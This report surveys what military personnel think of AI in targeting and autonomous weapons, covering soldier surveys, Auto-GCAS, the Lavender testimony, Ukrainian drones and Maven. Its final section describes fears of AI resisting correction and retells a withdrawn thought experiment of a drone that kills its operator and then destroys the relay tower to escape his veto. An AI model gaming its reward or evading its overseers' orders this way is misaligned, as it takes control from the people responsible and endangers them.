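| Lethal autonomous weapons | 88 | Fifteen open questions, to guide engineers developing fully autonomous lethal weapons |
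| Robots | 140 | Agreement with ten statements about robots on the battlefield, not necessarily armed ones |
| AI confidence | 22 | How confident an AI would have to be before the soldier acted against a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle |
| AI confidence under two sets of orders | 10 | How confident an AI would have to be under "weapons tight" (fire only at identified enemies) and "weapons free" (fire at anything not identified as friendly) |

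### What the soldiers wanted

Mezzacappa and colleagues found that some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would use one if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and attack by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that only watches for targets or identifies them. The researchers do not say how many soldiers took each position.

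The researchers conclude that respondents generally encouraged the development of these weapons. But the questionnaire was meant to help engineers build them, which probably tilted the soldiers' answers towards advice and away from objections. The researchers also admit that they did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons clearly enough, so some of the encouragement may have been for weapons that need a person's approval.

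Soldiers expected the weapons to make their units deadlier, improve their chances of survival and reduce their workload. They did not see the weapons as "battle buddies" or as substitutes for human fighters. Their complaints were mostly practical, about battery life, bad weather, lost network connections and machines that cannot adapt to unexpected events. Some answers indicated that soldiers would have to stay near the machine and watch it closely, which would cancel much of the saving in workload.

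They also had three requirements specific to AI. The weapon must distinguish targets from everything else, show its status and how it reached its conclusions, and let commanders and operators control it throughout an attack. They particularly wanted an emergency stop to prevent friendly fire and harm to bystanders. This does not imply that they wanted to approve every shot, because a human on the loop could also use an emergency stop. The stop would need a working connection, which these soldiers did not expect to always have.

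In their open-ended answers, soldiers wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90 percent accuracy, and some wanted 100 percent for friendly troops and civilians. But when asked how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, they answered 70 to 80 percent on average. These answers may be consistent, because the second question covered several stages of an attack. A soldier might look more closely at a bush if the AI were 70 percent confident, but want near certainty before firing into it.

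An AI's reported confidence is also different from its accuracy. A badly calibrated system could report 95 percent confidence and be wrong half the time. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the thresholds because so few soldiers answered these questions, and the thresholds should not be used as the basis for a weapon's design.

Soldiers wanted evidence such as a weapon's success and failure rates in similar missions. They most valued their own experience with a weapon in difficult conditions, followed by the experience of other soldiers. They also wanted disinterested third parties to test the weapon, which would exclude the Armaments Center.

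### Measuring trust while the drones break

The same laboratory tried to measure trust while soldiers used the machines. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers. The events ranged from a table-top war game with robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 to live firing with an armed four-legged robot. Other soldiers fought in a virtual environment or used the machines in platoon exercises.

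Some of these events could show how trust changes with experience. Eleven members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, after platoon missions and after larger company missions. At the live-fire event, the researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with varying success.

That event ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it aligned its weapon and finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably call the broken drones an important data point on trust. Few survey scenarios include a weapon that breaks while the soldier is still learning to use it.

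The paper describes methods and gives no trust scores because the analysis was still under way. Its questionnaire, which a major and a sergeant first class from West Point helped design, asked soldiers to choose between AI and a human comrade for jobs such as providing covering fire or guarding a flank. The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing general ones about trust in automation draw mainly on civilians or young troops with little experience of operations. However, factor analysis, which checks which answers rise and fall together, showed that the answers did not group as they should if the questions measured trust, perhaps because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

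### Air controllers and the pilot overhead

Joint terminal attack controllers accompany ground troops and direct air strikes, sometimes very close to their own side. Joint fires observers give them information about targets. From 2014 to early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned about 450 people in these two jobs, from all the services, about crewed aircraft and drones. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018) describes the work, and *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019) is the full study.

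Human pilots at distant bases flew the drones, which were not autonomous, so the study mainly concerns whether troops trust a remote pilot.

*Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) describes a survey in which respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians. Almost 90 percent preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to a passage from Schneider and Macdonald's 2017 article quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). When both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, 63 percent still preferred one, though *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) disputes that figure.

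Many respondents said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning a feeling of reassurance. They wanted a pilot who was in some danger too and whose main job was to support ground troops. Some imagined drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the soldiers below. Many also wrote in the name of a particular aircraft, although the survey had not asked for one. Almost half of these entries named the A-10, a slow, heavily armed jet designed to support ground troops. But one controller said "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform".

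In interviews, Macdonald and Schneider asked controllers to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s and one with a pilot aboard, and the controllers chose the single aircraft. The question is a clever way to separate their views of the aircraft from their views on where its pilot should be, but it is rather artificial because no controller had worked with a remotely piloted A-10. Askonas and Howard compare it to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would prefer one horse or ten horseless carriages.

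Controllers may have preferred crewed aircraft partly because of the limits of drone cameras. Foreign Affairs' *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply to the study, concedes that drone pilots saw the battlefield through a "soda straw", with sharp video but a narrow field of view. A pilot in a cockpit could take in the wider scene faster. On this account, the controllers' preference was reasonable when friendly troops were close to the target, and better drones would change it.

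Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one, so their "trust" is close to reliance. They set out to explain why the controllers held these views about drones, not to establish whether the views were right.

#### Does experience help?

Askonas and Howard, one of whom had directed both crewed aircraft and drones in Iraq, thought the most likely explanation was that most controllers had seldom worked with drones. Macdonald and Schneider had tested this. On average, only 20 percent of the strikes or other missions that respondents had controlled involved drones. Respondents with an above-average share preferred drones slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Those who had more contact with drone pilots preferred drones twice as often, but this difference was not statistically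 significant either.

These results do not rule out an effect of experience. Any effect of extensive experience with drones is hard to detect when most people in a sample have little. For security reasons, the survey also did not identify members of special operations units, who had the most experience with armed drones.

Anderson and colleagues, several of whom flew drones, also criticised the sample. Observers are not qualified to control air strikes, and about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, who had an obvious reason to prefer them. Macdonald and Schneider used a snowball sample, in which respondents refer researchers to people they know, so groups of friends with similar opinions may have had too much weight.

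But they mainly argue that controllers used drones constantly. In the fighting against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at serious risk, and some hit within 25 metres of the troops. These strikes are strong evidence that troops would rely on a drone in the situation where survey respondents preferred a pilot overhead.

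But a controller who used a drone did not necessarily prefer it. He might have wanted an A-10 and taken the Reaper because it was already there. Anderson and colleagues reply that drone strikes kept increasing even as more crewed aircraft arrived, and that Reapers carried small, precise missiles that suited fighting in cities. This is plausible, but the survey closed before most of that fighting, so controllers could have distrusted drones in 2014 and had good reason to trust them by 2016.

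Askonas and Howard point out that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had suffered one documented friendly-fire incident from a drone and dozens from crewed aircraft. They concede that crewed aircraft were more numerous, so the comparison is inexact. A fair comparison would use the number of incidents per close-support mission.

The survey is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than about drones. If controllers want a pilot who shares their danger, they may trust a weapon with no pilot even less. But they already rely on guided bombs and artillery shells, and might come to think of an autonomous weapon as one of those. Anderson and colleagues similarly object to the study's wider claims because a controller who talks to a Reaper pilot by radio is working with another person, which gives little evidence of how he would work with a machine.

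### A system that takes the controls

Fighter pilots have longer experience with a machine that overrides them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot may have passed out from the force of a turn or lost track of which way is up. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of deaths in the F-16.

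ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) includes slides, cleared for release by the Air Force in 2017, that describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the system despite the lives it could save. Engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had made them trust or distrust the system. False alarms affected their trust most. Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and a computer that takes the controls too early could ruin an attack or get the pilot killed.

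The engineers had dealt with this by measuring how late pilots would pull up on their own. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. This showed how late the system had to act for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The time between that point and the last moment the jet could still clear the ground became the "nuisance budget", and the system had to act within it.

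Other design choices helped. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the danger grows, so the pilot can see that the system is about to act. It then levels the wings and pulls up hard, as pilots learn to do in training. The test pilots had also repeatedly seen the system work. Lyons works for the laboratory that developed it, and test pilots are unusually well informed about new equipment, so their trust is only a rough guide to the trust of pilots in an ordinary squadron.

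The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in operational F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, and the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. *Auto GCAS*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The counts may differ only because they were last updated at different times.

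*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, conducted soon after the system entered service. In what appears to be the same survey, only about 12 percent had experienced the system taking control. Most of the others must have formed their opinions from training, colleagues' stories and videos. In later interviews with 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots, some spoke favourably of the system.

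Trust therefore seems to have grown, though these studies did not follow the same pilots from the early resistance through the later saves. The system had also changed, so pilots who objected to an early version that might interrupt them could have accepted a later one that rarely did, without trusting machines in general any more than before. If so, their resistance was useful because it made the engineers take false alarms seriously.

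Pilots can also trust the system too much. They can switch it off, but Lyons and colleagues worry more about pilots who fly more recklessly because they expect it always to save them. Its designers expected it to prevent at most 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

### A wingman without a pilot

The interviews with 166 pilots also covered an autonomous wingman, an aircraft that would fly itself and take general instructions from the pilot leading the flight. The pilots' most common worry was that it would add to their workload. They also doubted its reliability and ability to adapt, and disliked having no human decision-maker in its cockpit. Some worried about hacking, accountability or the wingman flying into them.

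The pilots also saw advantages in a wingman that could carry extra weapons, jam enemy missile batteries or attack targets too dangerous for a person. But the researchers had asked each pilot to name the biggest barrier to trust, so the interviews identify their doubts but don't measure how many would have refused to fly with one. The pilots had only a written description of the wingman, and for most of them it was still a distant idea.

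Auto-GCAS is an encouraging but limited precedent for the wingman. It does one thing, for a few seconds, and the pilot who survives can watch the recording and see that it was right. A wingman would make many kinds of decision over a whole mission. If it attacked a truck, the pilot might never find out whether the truck was a proper target, so pilots would learn much less from experience about whether to trust it.

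Lyons has since studied what happens when one drone in a group performs badly. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that fighter pilots did not lose trust in similar drones when one was unreliable, though their workload rose. The higher workload supports the pilots' main worry about wingmen, since someone has to monitor the unreliable drone.

### Do enlisted members differ from officers?

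There is very little direct evidence of enlisted personnel's views. Most soldiers in the Armaments Center's trust research were enlisted infantry or infantry officers, but the paper does not report the two groups' answers separately. The larger survey collected little information about its respondents. Air Force fighter pilots are all officers, while air controllers include both sergeants and officers.

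Comparing separate studies does not settle the question either, because the studies collected opinions differently. Infantry soldiers could write whatever they liked, and they brought up batteries and weather. The senior officers in Lushenko's experiment rated a set of features that did not include battery life, and they reacted most strongly to civilian deaths. Some of the infantry soldiers also demanded perfect accuracy in identifying civilians, and both groups were more comfortable with AI that gathers information than with AI that attacks.

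Enlisted personnel and officers may see these weapons somewhat differently. The sergeant who launches a drone is likely to know how often it fails and may be standing near it when it does, while the officer who orders the launch is more likely to be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Enlisted personnel are also younger on average and less likely to have a degree, so even a clear difference in their views might come from age or education.

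A soldier's job may shape views of autonomous weapons more than rank does. An infantry lieutenant and her platoon sergeant use the same equipment in the same conditions, and they could easily agree with each other more than either would with a naval officer at a war college. Researchers could test this by asking everyone in several platoons the same questions after the same exercise and reporting the answers by rank. They would also have to keep each soldier's answers from his superiors.

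Even a good comparison of this kind would describe only soldiers in training. In an exercise, a drone that mistakes a friendly soldier for an enemy drops a training round, and the soldiers can discuss the mistake afterwards. Direct testimony from soldiers, especially in Ukraine, is limited, so *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* relies on secondary accounts.

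## Interviews with people who used AI targeting in war

A few people who have used AI to choose or attack real targets have described the work to reporters or to Congress. They are too few to show what share of any armed force holds a given view, and they are not a random sample. Many are anonymous, and the rest mostly speak with their superiors' knowledge. But they can describe how a targeting office worked during a war, which readers can't learn from the surveys and exercises.

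### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed testimony is in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system they had used in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said it learned the characteristics of known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. A separate system, the Gospel, marked buildings, and a third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

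According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and judged 90 percent correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. To confirm the identity of suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

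A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The expected civilian deaths were checked afterwards, but two of the officers said the army had set the permitted number in advance, at up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

B. considered the most common mistake to be that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking that the target was a man could not catch this, and the air force would bomb the man who now had the phone at home with his family.

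The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain because it came from one early sample. If it held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. But B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and lower thresholds normally bring more errors. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender also began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The early sample therefore doesn't establish the error rate of the later lists.

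The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the army approved Lavender's lists wholesale. Another, A., said the high limits on civilian deaths applied for most of his service. They may have worked in different operations rooms, or misremembered a chaotic month.

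### How the officers felt about it

B. trusted Lavender more than he trusted his colleagues. Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he preferred a statistical mechanism to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." A second officer defended the error rate, arguing that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept some mistakes.

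Others were less comfortable. One, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, was bothered that the team had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Another had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him then, but he told the magazine, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

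B. was disturbed by a strike on a battalion commander that he and his colleagues expected to kill more than 100 civilians. He objected to the number of deaths that commanders had accepted, and that objection would have applied equally if a human analyst had found the target.

Automation bias probably explains only some of this. B. said that officers checked Lavender's work at first and stopped as it kept "getting it right", which is broadly consistent with earlier research on accurate automation. But he also described superiors who shouted for more targets, and the officers said they had to treat the machine's choices more or less as orders. An officer who skips a check because the rules allow it is not simply being inattentive. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure for quantity and tired analysts, which seems about right.

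The pressure may also explain why personnel in the Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system, who presumably didn't face it, were more willing to overrule the algorithm.

### The denial and the Washington Post

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is a terrorist. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

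The military's denial that it makes any such predictions is hard to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the military's AI centre for signals intelligence described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The statement about checks is harder to dismiss because it is mainly about what the directives require, and an army can require analysts to examine each target even if they don't do so in practice.

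In December 2024, The Washington Post published *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people. Three of them confirmed that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants. Vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction. The army reduced this to one when the war began.

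One of Dwoskin's sources thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." An intelligence officer described poorly trained soldiers who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another source said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote to their West Point study. They conclude that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Dwoskin herself draws neither conclusion, and only the second is convincing. Her reporting shows that some targets received hours of work, but it also supports the most damaging part of B.'s account, the check that the target was a man.

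The point about commanders is a good one, though B. had already emphasized it. People decided what score was high enough, how much corroboration to require and how many civilian deaths to allow. Better software would not have corrected those decisions if they were wrong.

An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but Dwoskin reports that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Because those commanders did not know when they were relying on an algorithm, they could hardly have calibrated their trust in it.

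One soldier complained about a method much cruder than AI. His unit had to estimate how many civilians were in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided that by the district's normal population. A building with an occupancy of 25 percent or less got a green light, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. The soldier was stunned that the method ignored phones that were switched off and children who had none.

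### Who talks in Israel

Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, which affects what the public hears. People who have approval tend to be proud of the systems. Aviv Kohavi, a retired chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system produced 100 a day. A former intelligence officer, who may have been describing the same output, called the Gospel, one of these systems, "a mass assassination factory" in comments to +972 Magazine quoted by The Conversation.

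The anonymous critics have motives too. B. said he spoke partly because he thought the killing would help Hamas recruit and make Israelis less safe. Two former senior commanders told Dwoskin that the intelligence corps' focus on AI was a significant reason the October attack surprised it. Others said the corps had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, so some of the critics may have argued against that focus and lost.

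A September 2024 essay in the London Review of Books draws on intelligence veterans who are even less typical. One, David, had signed a letter with 41 other reservists refusing to keep serving in the war, and two others had organised a similar letter in 2014. David said commanders turned his surveillance unit into a targeting unit when the war began. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said. Some of his colleagues were shocked by the civilian deaths but kept their moral feelings out of their work, and others did not care.

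People who refuse to serve are a poor guide to what those who stay think. Their accounts of procedure are more useful, especially when they admit something that reflects badly on them. For example, the officer who admitted adding 1,200 names had nothing obvious to gain by it.

The investigations support each other, but perhaps less than they appear to. Their sources are anonymous, so the same officer could have spoken to two publications without readers knowing.

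### Drone pilots in Ukraine

The Ukrainian accounts are mostly about AI inside the weapon. A pilot flies a small explosive drone using video from its camera, and Russian jamming can cut the pilot's link to the drone just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, reports that Ukrainians can add such software to a drone for about $25.

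Jamming is the main reason they want it. Another is that Russia has more soldiers, which is also why Ukraine took up drones early in the war. Kirichenko writes that AI has raised the accuracy of these drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. An increase from 40 to 80 percent means a crew could hit twice as many targets on average with the same number of drones. He does not say who measured the improvement or how, and the software may do much worse in fog or against a camouflaged vehicle than on a clear day.

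Two of the named pilots want targeting to include a human decision. Danylo, call sign "Kasper", of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, accepts AI that helps with targeting, but only after a person has identified the threat. Vasyl, call sign "Whiskas", of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, opposes fully autonomous targeting because he thinks algorithms should not be trusted with human lives.

Kasper's condition fits terminal guidance well, and the Pentagon would class a drone that uses it as semi-autonomous. But if jamming cuts the link after the pilot has chosen a target, the human is no longer in the loop, and nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or a soldier raises his hands a few seconds later. Kirichenko gives each pilot only about a sentence, so it isn't clear how either would feel about losing control in those seconds, or about a drone that hunted tanks by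 itself in an empty field.

Valerii Borovyk, who commands the White Eagle drone unit, expects swarms of drones to carry out missions autonomously. He may not welcome this, so his prediction does not show that commanders want more autonomy than their pilots do.

Some of the strongest claims about these weapons come from people who develop or promote them, though even they can be critical. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained "build-your-own" drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and soon failed. He may well be right, but he has a business reason to warn against cheap kits.

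The pilots gave their first names, call signs and brigades, so their units presumably knew about the interviews. Ukraine depends on foreign support, and a serving pilot who told an American military journal he was happy to let software choose whom to kill would embarrass his army. Kasper and Whiskas may believe what they said, but pilots who disagree with them have less reason to speak publicly.

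Their views also date from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026 The New York Times published "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." Pilots who have faced such drones might feel more strongly either that people should decide or that Ukraine needs such drones too.

### Maven and the war against Iran

American officials have spoken under their own names about AI in the 2026 war against Iran, but have said much less about what it is like to use. The fullest official account is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer submitted to a House subcommittee in May. Stanley wrote that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. That averages more than 170 a day, even over the full eleven weeks between the first strikes and his testimony.

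He wrote that the two systems had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". On the next page, he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The figures may describe different steps, such as a computer matching a weapon to a target and a headquarters agreeing on a plan. The difference matters for judging how long a person had to think.

Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven and was addressing legislators whose support he wanted. He says the question is now how to extend Maven from over 50,000 users to more than three million, rather than whether it works. His statement gives no error rate and describes no mistakes.

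Senior officers have commented only briefly. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces use AI to process large amounts of data and said that humans make the final targeting decisions, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026). Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, praised an AI tool that had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to Seck's *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026). That tool helped drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats, so praise for it does not imply support for letting AI pick targets.

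When Senator Mark Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks whether AI was assisting targeting decisions, Marks replied that he could not go into depth in an open hearing about the drone system they were discussing, according to a transcript from Capitol Releases. Legislators had little other information. The news outlet NOTUS ran an article titled *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

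Retired officers can speak more freely, but they did not fight in this war. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports finding and striking a target and AI that controls the process. Lushenko expressed a similar view in Small Wars Journal (2026), calling tools like Maven strong assets but saying the armed forces need rules on how to use them and who is accountable for misuse.

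#### The school in Minab

A US missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 165 people. The Republic reported in March 2026 that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. The data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. This does not establish that AI chose the school. A human analyst working from the same file could have made the same mistake, and so could a person who carefully reviewed the result before approving it.

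Speed may still have mattered, since a slower process gives more people a chance to notice that a file is old. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, defence analyst Clark says conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work. Software may account for the same factors, but finding out how it produced its answer is almost impossible.

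The strike was part of the context when critics of AI targeting testified in Washington on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their argument that human approval may not amount to control, because AI shortens the time to intervene. B.'s 20 seconds are an obvious example. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* apparently announced this hearing. It lists five witnesses from universities, think tanks and human rights groups, and includes +972 Magazine's investigation among the documents submitted.

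The notice identifies none of the five as a serving member of the armed forces. Their warning is a serious argument about how approval works, but it isn't testimony from people who approved strikes on Iran. Officials with clearance have described Maven's successes and outside critics its dangers, but the captains and sergeants who worked the night shift have said almost nothing in public, so there is no American account comparable to B.'s.

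### Moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting mental and moral damage that can come from taking part in or witnessing acts that violate one's own beliefs. In September 2026, some chaplains in US Army Europe and Africa attended a conference on how AI might affect it. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the training covered the detachment that can come with flying attack drones by camera, and automated systems that leave troops less time to think about the morality of what they are doing.

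Jesse Kirkpatrick, a military ethicist at George Mason University, told Campbell that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". He also described a paradox of distance, in which a drone operator far from the battlefield may help kill a man after watching him plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening.

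Those two mechanisms seem to put different people at risk. The first affects drone crews, who may watch a target for a whole day. An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds never sees the milk or the children, but may later realise that he was responsible for a decision he barely made. AI could therefore reduce one kind of moral injury while increasing another.

The Israeli testimony fits either possibility. B. said the machine's coldness made killing easier, which suggests some protection at the time. The officer who added 1,200 names realized how serious this was only in retrospect. Neither man said he had suffered a moral injury, and David's growing distress concerned the number of deaths in Gaza more than the software. The Belgian trainees felt slightly less responsible after AI advice, but feeling less responsible during an experiment might protect a soldier or might only delay the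 guilt.

Kirkpatrick says it is still an open question whether AI increases moral injury at all. Timothy Broglio, the Catholic archbishop for the US military, is more worried. Clarke (2026), in *Archbishop Broglio warns U.S. soldiers are increasingly at risk of ‘moral injury’*, reports that Broglio's concern is growing as operators increasingly manage battlefield acts from a physical and moral distance.

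Chaplains may notice moral injury before anyone else, since troops can tell them things they would not tell a commander or a reporter. But chaplains mostly hear from people who are already troubled, and the conference was preparing them for cases they expect to see. To find out whether AI makes moral injury more common, researchers would have to follow analysts who approved an algorithm's targets and analysts in the same war who developed targets by hand, and keep questioning both groups for years after they went home.

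## What military people say about losing control of AI

People who fear losing control of military AI may mean at least four different things. Major Hale, the hypothetical artillery officer, could face all four with her loitering munitions. A munition might mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. Her headquarters might send her so many recommended targets that she approves them without checking them. Enemy software might respond automatically to her attack, and her own side's software might respond to that, until a border clash became a war that no commander had chosen. Or a munition might have learned in training that it scores fewer hits when it is recalled, and start avoiding recall orders.

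The last of these, a system that works against the order itself, is a different problem from a lost radio link. Jamming would also leave Hale unable to recall the munition, but a better radio would fix only the jamming.

Researchers have covered these fears very unevenly:

| Fear | What researchers have asked military people |
|---|---|
| A weapon attacks the wrong target | Asked often. Over 86 percent of Australian cadets rated targeting accuracy an important risk, and American soldiers said how accurate a weapon would have to be. |
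| Human approval becomes a formality | Not asked directly. Experiments at West Point and in Brussels measured whether people followed bad advice and how responsible they felt. |
| Fighting escalates faster than commanders can stop it | Not asked directly. Senior American officers rated their trust in AI that shapes strategy, but not the chance that it would widen a war. |
| An AI system resists correction | Not asked in any of the American, Australian or European surveys. |

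The Australian cadets who were concerned about "loss of human control" and the West Point cadets who worried about AI's dangers may have feared a system that resists correction, but their answers are too vague to count as evidence of that. A system could resist correction without malice, as one does in the best-known military story on the subject.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story about something that never happened. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …*, the story was about a simulated drone whose job was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no.

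In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites but got none when the operator told it not to strike. It killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

The drone in this story is rewarded in training for destroying missile sites but not for obedience, so anything that prevents an attack becomes an obstacle, even though the drone doesn't hate anyone or want to be free. Deducting points for killing the operator blocks only one way around that obstacle.

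On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction to its account of the conference. In it, Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and told Business Insider that Hamilton's comments had been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

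Hamilton therefore withdrew his claim that the event had happened, but he still thought a drone might plausibly turn on its operator. That view is notable coming from a colonel directly responsible for testing the Air Force's AI. But he is one officer, and he took the scenario from outside the armed forces, so the episode doesn't show that work with real drones gave him the idea. In an interview the year before, he had raised a more ordinary problem, that AI is "very brittle" and easy to trick.

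The scenario is also flawed because the drone needed permission to fire at a missile site but apparently not at its operator. The War Zone asked why the designers would only take away points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible, for example by blocking the weapon from firing in certain areas. A penalty would still leave the system able to attack them, so a sensible engineer would want a lock on the weapon, and the software would have to be unable to alter that lock.

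The public reaction was much bigger than the evidence justified. Stratton and Kehrt, in The War Horse, describe social media filling with references to Skynet, the military AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces how a screenshot of the conference report spread online. According to a Worldcrunch article, many people, including reporters, believed the story, perhaps partly because the scenario might not be so far-fetched.

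In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, a colonel's thought experiment about a rogue drone became a worldwide news story. The reaction shows that the public was ready to believe in such a drone, but it is almost no evidence of what soldiers thought, because nobody surveyed them about it. The coverage may even have made their views harder to find out, since officers who saw it had a good reason to keep their own thought experiments to themselves.

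In 2016, before Hamilton raised the subject, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator Conundrum" over machines that use AI and can kill. He asked how anyone would know "what is in the vehicle's mind" if people could build a vehicle that had one. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require AI to be "governable", which means that a person can turn it off if it goes wrong. The principle doesn't address whether this would work on a system that had learned to avoid being turned off.

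### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

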